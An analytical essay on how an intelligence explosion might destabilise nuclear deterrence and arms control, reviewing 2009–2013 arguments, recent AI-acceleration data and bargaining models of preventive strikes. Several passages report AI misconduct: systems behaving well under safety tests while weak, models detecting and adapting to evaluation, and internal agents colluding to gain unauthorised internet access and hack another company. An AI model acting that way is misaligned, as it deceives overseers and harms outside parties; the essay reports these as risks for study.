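# Intelligence explosions as a threat to arms control and strategic stability: the arguments of 2009 to 2013

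## Background: the intelligence explosion, nuclear stability and the writers who joined them

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability that occurs when AI systems design better AI systems. In 2009 Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with the Singularity Institute (a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote a conference paper on what such an event would mean for arms control. Over the next four years he and a few others, chiefly Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist James Miller, developed the argument that if one country's AI systems began to improve themselves a few months before anyone else's, that country might gain such a large lead that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protected them. Expecting this, the rivals would have reason to race, or even to attack while they still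 could. A treaty might prevent the race, but inspectors would find software harder to check than missiles.

None of the four writers was a specialist in nuclear strategy, and the machines they wrote about did not exist. Specialists have since taken up the subject in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where experts on AI and national security examine how a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would affect international stability.

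### From Good to Chalmers

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", and he expected it to exist by 2000.

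Academics mostly ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion for 45 years, while people discussed it on internet forums and in popular books. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) presented it as an argument with numbered premises. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter called the result the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters".

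The argument depends most on its last step, which assumes what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, 49 generations multiply capability a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never passes about 21 per cent, however long the process runs, and there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that among humans a modest difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, already makes the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. He added that faster hardware could make up for some of the shortfall.

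The speed of an intelligence explosion matters more to nuclear rivals than its endpoint. Chalmers was cautious about speed. His "soon after" officially means "within decades", although he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the step from AI+ to AI++. If the rise took decades, a lagging country would have plenty of time to catch up by copying, spying or buying, so the arms control writers' arguments depend on a much faster explosion than Chalmers was prepared to defend. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a recent restatement, helps to show where that speed could come from by distinguishing improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. The software feedback loop has the shortest delays because each round requires only training new models, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

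The military argument also assumes that an intelligence explosion would improve the abilities that matter in war. Chalmers warned that a runaway increase in programming skill might not bring with it "an ability to wage warfare or make peace". He suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion an interesting one, but he called the matter an open question. It is still unclear whether a country whose AI systems were the best at AI research could also disarm its enemies.

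A defeater, for Chalmers, is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational: people may not want to build such systems, or may use laws, money or armies to stop each other from building them. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely reason why an intelligence explosion might never happen. In a footnote, though, he described asking cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government would try to prevent AI or AI+, given the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers remarked that one might expect an arms race. Shulman and Armstrong started from this point in 2011: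 competition between states may remove the motive for restraint on which motivational defeaters depend.

### Nuclear stability and arms control

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by attacking first or by rushing to arm. It rests on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union could have won nothing by a nuclear attack on the United States that was worth the cities it would have lost in retaliation.

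Deterrence only works if the victim can still retaliate. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, and missile submarines usually provide it. Even if an enemy destroyed every British base in a morning, the submarine on patrol could still retaliate. To escape deterrence, a country would need to carry out a disarming strike, an attack that destroys or disables the other side's ability to retaliate. A way of finding all the submarines at once would make such a strike much more feasible.

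Preemptive and preventive strikes are easy to confuse. A state strikes preemptively because it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel gave that reason for destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians still argue about whether an Egyptian attack was coming. A state strikes preventively because it expects the other side to become too strong later. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, years before it could have yielded a weapon. Diplomats can sometimes calm the sort of crisis that leads to preemption. Reassurance does less to avert a preventive strike because of what bargaining theorists call a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it is stronger, so the bargain fails. Even if Iraq had promised never to use a bomb, Israel could not have been sure that Iraq would keep the promise once it had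 one.

Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, proposed judging any new technology by how fast it advances and spreads, how it affects deterrence and defence, and whether it directly affects decisions in a crisis. An intelligence explosion is by definition extreme on the first criterion, but its effect on deterrence has to be argued for.

In arms control, rivals try to manage such dangers by agreement. An agreement has to set limits, let the parties check them, and give everyone a reason to keep to them. The limits can be substantial. The United States and the Soviet Union once held about 31,000 and 40,000 nuclear warheads, and *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* puts the United States and Russia at roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each after the reductions. It also notes that no other nuclear-armed state has negotiated a limit on its arsenal.

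Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, often determines what an agreement can cover. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in outer space, where outsiders could detect a violation fairly easily. Underground tests, which were harder to detect, stayed legal.

No court can compel a nuclear power to comply with a treaty, so the other parties must enforce it themselves by imposing sanctions or building up their own arms, which takes time. Breakout is a violator's rapid move from the start of a breach to a capability the others can no longer counter. A country that secretly builds a few dozen extra missiles has not broken out in any serious sense, since its rivals can find them and build more of their own. The fear about AI is that a breakout could be complete before rivals have agreed on a response.

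Some of the writers wanted something stronger than a treaty. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to block any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. (The note was published in a journal in 2006 and was based on remarks that Bostrom had published in 2002.) A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everybody had reason to enforce on everybody else. All of these could solve global coordination problems, and arms races come first on Bostrom's list of such problems. The drawback is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. Bostrom also observed that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching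 up. This worry, central to the later texts, was in circulation some years before anyone connected it to nuclear deterrence in detail.

### The texts, in order

Several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down. People who expected an intelligence explosion had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) responded to this pessimism and aimed to explain how the case of intelligent software differs from the nuclear one. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey that first came out in 2013, he argued that the unprecedented danger might push world leaders to cooperate more than usual, and that early AI systems could help police an agreement by sifting mass surveillance data.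 The survey counters the first claim with an argument by the physicist Mark Gubrud that automation could make countries more self-reliant, and so less inclined to cooperate.

Sources disagree about who wrote this paper. The bibliographic record and the survey's text name only Shulman. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, credits "Shulman & Armstrong (2009)", as does a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Kaj Sotala therefore helped write texts with each attribution. The confusion probably comes from the 2011 text on the same theme, which Shulman and Armstrong did write together.

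Shulman next wrote about whole brain emulation, which is software that copies the functioning of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He presented the argument at Oxford on 27 January 2010 in a talk called *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The written version, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), gives no month, and the economist Robin Hanson called it undated in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Shulman considered groups of emulated minds whose members would willingly accept deletion for the good of the group. He argued that a society of them might fight a nuclear war that no human society would risk, and that mixed teams of emulations could inspect rival states without leaking their secrets. He called the attack in his war scenario a "preemptive strike", though not in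 the usual sense, since nobody in the scenario is about to attack the aggressor.

In April 2010 John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, sided with the pessimists. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that a global ban on strong AI would fail for the same reasons as nuclear disarmament and would be far harder to verify, since "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage". He thought that if the United States alone gave up the technology, rogue states would have even more reason to pursue it. He wanted the government to fund research into AI that would not endanger people, with panels of scientists choosing the projects, as they do for medical research at the National Institutes of Health.

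The fullest comparison between the nuclear and AI cases is an extended abstract that Shulman and Armstrong posted in April 2011. They wrote it for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited and published in 2012. They concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but that controlling AI would be harder. The abstract is a few pages of outline and leaves most of the defence of these positions for later. It refers readers to a "full paper" for a game-theoretic model of the race, but that paper seems never to have appeared.

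Miller's 2012 book *Singularity Rising* put the most emphasis on the military stakes. In a passage he posted under the title *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he argued that the first nation with an obedient "ultra-AI" could immediately shut down its rivals' projects, and he extended this reasoning as far as nuclear war. The same year, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued that governments might not negotiate seriously until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of human-level AI plain to everyone, and that such AI might then arrive before the negotiations were finished.

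Sotala and Yampolskiy issued their survey as a technical report in July 2013, and a journal published a revised version in December 2014. They gathered these scattered proposals and judged an arms race to be among the worst possible scenarios, but admitted that the best form of regulation was unclear.

In October 2013, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the discussion a formal model of development teams racing to build the first AI. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016. Two of its three authors had promised a model of a risky race in 2011, and this paper is the closest they came to producing one.

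## The argument from comparison with nuclear weapons: how a lead of months might disarm a rival

In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong tried to explain why AI might upset the balance between nuclear powers when so many other new weapons had not. They conceded that most military uses of AI would not upset it. Drones had become much more important by then but had done little to change the balance between the leading militaries, because a state with slightly worse drones could fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones. A country that keeps its second-strike capability does not have to match its enemy's newest equipment, so AI that only improved drones would leave deterrence much as it was.

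They thought an intelligence explosion would be different because it would speed up the development of new military capabilities in general. They imagined a government that sets up an "AI Manhattan Project", gets advanced AI a few months or years before anyone else, and then starts an intelligence explosion. A rival only a few months behind might still be many generations of technology behind, at least until its own explosion began. They argued that a gap that large is much more likely than any single new generation of weapons to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

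This last claim is plausible, but it is only a comparison and leaves open how likely disarmament would be. If, for illustration, each new generation of weapons had a 2 per cent chance of making a disarming strike possible, independently of the others, a lead of ten generations would give about an 18 per cent chance, and a lead of fifty about 64 per cent. The total rises only because each generation brings a fresh chance. If a country's ability to retaliate rests on something physical, such as the difficulty of seeing through deep water, the fiftieth generation may fail for the same reason as the first. Shulman and Armstrong did not discuss how whoever held the lead would find submarines or stop missiles, so they gave no grounds for choosing between these two possibilities.

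### What a lead of months is worth

To see the arithmetic behind "many generations", suppose a rival reaches every stage L months after the leader, and an intelligence explosion makes research k times faster. By the time the rival's own explosion starts, the leader has had L months at the faster pace, so it is ahead by k times L months of ordinary progress. The values below are illustrations, not forecasts.

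| Acceleration (k) | Lag of six months | Lag of four months | Lag of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 8 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 3 years 4 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 50 years | 33 years 4 months | 8 years 4 months |

A one-year lead in weapons technology is not unusual between great powers, but a fifty-year lead would be like having the intercontinental missiles of 1970 against a rival with the biplanes of 1920.

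MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that advanced AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If so, the realistic rows are those with a k of at least 10. They illustrated that speed by imagining the years since 1925 at ten times the pace, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. On the same scale, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 would have lasted about five months. In their illustration everyone speeds up together, though, whereas Shulman and Armstrong's argument needed one country to speed up alone.

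The gap also stops growing once both sides are moving at the same k, and if the leader reaches some limit, the rival catches up L months later. A leader who wanted a lasting advantage would have to use the gap to stop the rival. Shulman and Armstrong thought that, with a large gap, this would take far less money and far fewer lives than preserving the US nuclear monopoly would have.

Leaks shrink the gap. If the rival can copy the leader's results after a month, it is never more than a month behind, whatever the state of its own research. If the leader is working at ten times the usual speed, that month equals ten months of ordinary progress. At a hundred times the usual speed it equals more than eight years, so copying helps against a very fast explosion only if it is almost immediate. A spy might do better by stealing the AI system itself, because the rival could then begin its own explosion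 at once if it had enough chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

The time needed for production and testing may reduce the value of a lead more than espionage does. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Suppose AI speeds up four-fifths of the work on a new weapon a hundredfold, while the remaining fifth, building and testing it, takes as long as ever. The whole project then goes only 4.8 times as fast, and a six-month lag is equivalent to 29 months of work at the old pace instead of 50 years. Even infinitely fast research could not raise that figure above 30 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, quick in mathematics and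 computer science and slower wherever experiments are slow or expensive. Weapons that have to work at sea or in orbit seem to belong with the slow fields, while cyberweapons are closer to the quick ones.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, agreed that AI which speeds up its own development would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But AI research has its own bottleneck, which Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Progress cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and Ord expected the most explosive phase to end when developers could not shorten it any further.

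The loop is slow at present because training a leading model can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* At that rate a six-month lead is worth at most two generations of AI, not "many". Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and better methods may shorten the run, but they say it is unclear how far either can go.

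### Five bomb tests

To judge how likely one government is to get there months or years before anyone else, Shulman and Armstrong looked at when the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gaps between successive tests run from three to eight years. They pointed out that two of the followers had help. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Britain had formally taken part in it. Without that help the gaps would presumably have been longer. If an AI race had a lag of four years and a k of 10, the leader would be 40 years ahead.

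Five dates are enough to support the modest conclusion that a country can keep a lead of several years in a decisive weapon even when its main rival knows that the weapon works and has spies inside the project. This counts against the view that big secrets always get out in time.

The dates cannot show how long a typical lag in AI would be. They all come from one technology, and they are not independent, since every country after the first knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible. China also had Soviet technical help in the 1950s. The list includes only rivals that eventually caught up, leaving out countries that started a bomb programme and gave up. Much of the delay also came from making plutonium or enriched uranium, which spies could not steal in bulk. A trained AI system is a set of files, so a spy who copies it has the finished product, though not the chips to run it on.

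### A private prize and a shared risk

Shulman and Armstrong's second contrast was that nuclear weapons mainly endanger people when somebody uses them, while advanced AI might be dangerous merely to develop. The nearest nuclear precedent is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. They went ahead after informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. A more formal analysis reached the same conclusion in 1946, after the first test. Because the scientists thought the risk so small, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that the episode is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger risk.

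They thought the AI risk was larger because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and better protection against attack. An AI system with badly chosen goals might therefore behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and do great harm once it was strong. This was speculation in 2011, but Rendall and colleagues report that by 2026 leading systems could frequently tell when they were being tested and sometimes adapted their behaviour accordingly.

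A small accident of roughly the kind they had in mind has also happened. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, each assigned a cybersecurity test to do in isolation, coordinated with one another, gained internet access without permission and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The testing harmed an outside company even though OpenAI had not released the agents to the public.

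The state that wins the race gets most of the benefits, while everyone shares the risk of a disaster along the way. A state that slows down to reduce that risk bears all the disadvantages of the delay but gets only part of the benefit of the lower risk. Shulman and Armstrong used computing power to illustrate the conflict between speed and safety. More computing power lets a developer run its AI systems faster, or run many more copies of them, which speeds up research but makes it impossible for people to supervise the work in detail. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the danger to take the lead.

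The two contrasts are slightly in tension. A government that really believed in the accident risk would have less reason to race, since winning is worth little if the machine then destroys the winner. The bleak result depends on governments taking the military prize much more seriously than the danger. They may well do so, but the nuclear analogy does not establish it.

### Would it happen in one place?

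Everything so far assumes that an intelligence explosion happens inside one project and stays there for a while. Robin Hanson disputed this assumption in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shulman and Miller contributed guest posts, so both knew the objection before they wrote about arms races. The exchange became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

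Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team gained little from this large head start, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that an UberTool never appears because good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and those insights usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

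Hanson then listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks narrow the lead, as do shared standards, which make leaked information easier to use. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all others, but no single group of farmers or factory owners did anything comparable. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking much more easily in the later eras. In terms of the arithmetic above, he argued that a project working alone cannot reach a high k and that leaks will keep L small.

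Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He cared most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AI systems would build on their successes any more than human teams with good tools do. Yudkowsky returned to the returns on investing in intelligence in a 2013 technical report. He also observed that competitors share less when they think they are racing for the Holy Grail, which applies better to hostile governments than to the makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones in Hanson's example.

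Neither man changed his view much. Hanson (2023) argued in *What are reasonable AI fears* that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that the first two go together, because a technology that could improve itself would advance in lumps. If so, multiplying the three probabilities together would underestimate the chance of all three occurring. Another critic argued in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that the real crux is whether software can rapidly become far more capable than humans.

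Hanson's point about community looks weaker now than it did in 2008. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI systems can do expert-level research at about the running cost of today's systems, a single developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of people. A firm with the equivalent of millions of researchers might produce its own small insights, although it would still lack the experience of outside users. Hanson's point about leaks has held up better, as the recent history of the leading companies shows.

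### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The military argument needs a large k, and there is now some evidence on whether k has started to rise. AI certainly does much more of the work than it did. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures for its own research. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

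Chan and colleagues also put numbers on Chalmers's worry about diminishing returns. The outcome depends mainly on the return to research effort. If it is above 1, a growing AI workforce outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. They quote Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the return stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the models stylised. The result might not hold if, for instance, experiments need proportionally more computing power as the leading models grow.

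Even on these figures, the rival would not fall hopelessly behind at once. If a rival is four months behind the leader and the pace of progress follows the kind of curve that such models produce, the rival will be about four and a half months behind, measured in ordinary progress, when it automates its own research. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, the rival will be about 22 months behind. That is a serious gap, but it leaves more than a year in which to steal, copy, negotiate or attack.

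Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its model of that name, reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because the term there includes AI that merely helps scientists design and debug its successors, and this help may be real but still too small to change the trend. A published safety report still deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

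OpenAI's data look more dramatic. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on code they had not seen before. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

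The sevenfold figure may not measure k, because it has a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the sudden drop came from accumulated research taking effect together, and humans did most of that research. gw called this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming it was certainly right, which seems fair.

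The measure is also narrow. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's separate tests of research ability that the relevant skills are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

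A third set of figures is relevant to both leaks and speed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had got the same benefit from training its models to reason, a year or so after OpenAI, though many people credit the later jump to AI agents that write code. If nostalgebraist is right, a method that doubled one company's pace reached a competitor in about a year, and the competitor then caught up, as Hanson would have predicted. But a doubling is the mildest case in the table, and a one-year lag would be very long at a k of 10.

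### The distance between the United States and China

Edwards and Emberson, cited by Chan and colleagues, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. This is the nearest figure for the lag between the two leading countries, and a reasonable estimate of it, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. The true gap may well be longer, since companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, and a leader that had begun to automate its research would have good reason to keep that secret. Even with equally good models, the two countries would not be equal, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its chips.

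The developers are also companies rather than the governments that Shulman and Armstrong had in mind. The first reader to comment on their abstract rightly asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too. AI companies are now spending more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project, but they do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. A government that wanted to turn a company's lead into a military one would first have to take control of the company's systems, or at least get access to them before its rivals did.

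With a lag of four months and a k between 1 and 2, which is about what the capability indices suggest, the leading country is four to eight months of ordinary progress ahead. If the sevenfold change in OpenAI's prediction scores measured progress in general, the lead would be a little over two years. Both figures are far smaller than the gap of many generations that Shulman and Armstrong's argument requires. For a four-month lead to equal 30 years of ordinary progress, k would have to reach about 90, in weapons as well as in software, and the rival would have to keep failing to copy the leader's advances.

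## Thought experiments and bargaining theory: the incentive to strike first

In *Singularity Rising*, Miller imagined a state that is losing the race to build an obedient ultra-AI and expects the winner to dominate it from then on. He argued that such a state might launch a nuclear first strike even if retaliation would kill most of its own people. Believing that its rival was close to success could be enough to prompt the strike, even without proof.

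If Miller is right, fear of an intelligence explosion could start a nuclear war even if no intelligence explosion ever happens. The strike he described is preventive, not preemptive. Retaliation would be as terrible as it would have been during the Cold War, and the enemy's missile submarines would still work. Deterrence fails in his scenario because the attacker expects peace to be at least as bad as retaliation.

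### Shulman's two societies

In his 2010 paper on brain emulations, Shulman described a different way for deterrence to fail. He imagined a contest between two powers, one made up of self-concerned individuals and the other of self-sacrificing groups of emulations, which he called superorganisms. Each power can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

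Self-concerned individuals would not attack on these terms, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. The superorganisms would use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with new copies. Shulman concluded that losing 90 per cent of their members would be no worse for them than the deletion and replacement they go through every day.

The weapons and casualties are the same for both societies, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption that the emulations do not mind dying as long as other copies carry on. Shulman gave several reasons why minds copied from human brains might feel this way. Some people already believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On that view, an emulation replaced by a copy saved the night before loses no more than someone who forgets an evening. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted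 or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people fear death but would die for a cause, and a soldier who would do that once might do it a hundred million times if copies of her could take up her commitments.

He also thought that economic competition would favour such minds. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for an hour's work, then delete it and start a fresh copy. This might raise productivity severalfold. If wages fell to the cost of running the hardware, emulations that refused deletion could not earn enough to exist. He therefore expected an unregulated market to fill with superorganisms.

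The example also assumes that the survivors are physically able to rebuild. Shulman cited models in which an emulation economy doubles every few weeks. If the doubling time were three weeks, the attacker could replace a 90 per cent loss in about ten weeks, whereas a human population growing at 1 per cent a year would need about 230 years. But retaliation would kill emulations by destroying computers and power stations, which the survivors would need to rebuild. A completely destroyed enemy would also leave few spoils.

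The defender could also threaten to destroy every copy of the superorganism. A self-concerned person would see a 100 per cent chance of death as not much worse than a 90 per cent chance, but a superorganism could recover from losing 90 per cent of its copies and not from losing all of them. The threat might therefore deter it, if credible, but copies are easy to hide. Although no emulations exist, a human government could come close to their attitude if its decision-makers expected to survive in a bunker and did not care much about anyone outside it.

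### Why the two sides cannot make a deal

War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find one. One of his answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and reason to bluff. Another was the commitment problem. Robert Powell developed this second answer in 2006, arguing that a large and rapid shift in power can make war rational for the side that is losing power. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest treat Powell's work as the standard example of bargaining that ends in war even though both sides have complete information.

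A simple condition, with illustrative numbers, shows how this works. State A is losing the race to state B. Let everything in dispute between them be worth 1. If A attacks now, it expects to end up with a share p and to lose c in the war, so attacking is worth p − c.

If A waits, there are two periods to consider, one before B's AI becomes dominant and one after. Let d be the weight that A gives to the second period, which leaves 1 − d for the first. During the first period, the most that B can do to buy peace is to concede everything in dispute, which is worth 1 − d to A. In the second period A gets v, the value of life under a victorious B. B can promise to be more generous than that, but A has no reason to believe it. So A strikes if

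p − c > (1 − d) + d × v

Suppose that p is 0.5, c is 0.6 and d is 0.9. Attacking is then worth −0.1. If v is 0, meaning that A loses everything in dispute but B otherwise leaves it alone, waiting is worth 0.1 and A does not strike. If v is −0.5, because A expects occupation or something worse, waiting is worth −0.35 and A strikes. With these numbers, A strikes whenever v is below about −0.22.

The same condition applies to both thought experiments. In the last three rows of the table, p is 1 because a first strike destroys the enemy completely. A cost of 3 means that A considers the death of most of its people three times as bad as gaining everything in dispute would be good.

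| Case (d = 0.9 throughout) | p | c | v | Value of striking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly war, bearable defeat | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Waits |
| Costly war, unbearable defeat | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.35 | Strikes |
| Self-concerned individuals | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0.1 | Waits |
| Superorganisms | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Strikes |
| Humans who dread defeat | 1 | 3 | −3 | −2 | −2.6 | Strikes |

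Shulman's emulations strike because c is tiny, whereas Miller's state strikes because v is very low. With these numbers, v has to be below about −2.3, which means the government must regard life under its rival as roughly as bad as nuclear devastation. It might do so if it expected extermination or permanent subjugation, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", but not if it expected only to become poorer and less important.

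### How sure would a leader have to be?

So far A has known that its strike would work and that B's AI would become dominant. In reality it would know neither.

The strike in the second row of the table might fail to stop B's AI work. A would then suffer the full losses of the war and still have to live under B. Given this risk, striking is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75 per cent chance of success. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could be so confident. They think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and although a state could bomb data centres, the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

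An attacker that expected to lose less by attacking would not need such good odds. If c is 0.1 instead of 0.6, a 25 per cent chance of success is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore worried about limited attacks, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or possibly even tactical nuclear weapons, which the attacker might hope to keep from escalating. They pointed out that non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, since the attacker would expect milder retaliation. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in Perry World House's collection, arguing that a state with almost nothing to lose by attacking has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. This makes sabotage much more plausible than Miller's nuclear strike. But c must also include the risk that sabotage leads to a nuclear war, which a leader could easily underestimate.

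The threatened state also has to believe in the intelligence explosion. Suppose the strike is certain to work, but A is unsure whether B's AI will ever become dominant, and A would keep half of what is in dispute if B's AI did not. Striking then makes sense only if A is more than 72 per cent sure that B will dominate it. Doubt about whether the strike will work adds to doubt about whether B will dominate. With these numbers, a leader who was 90 per cent sure of both would strike, while one who was 85 per cent sure of both would wait.

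Few governments seem nearly that sure. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a slogan falls far short of a belief that would justify risking New York or Shanghai. They would worry most if there were clear evidence that the other side's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. In that case, they think a state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

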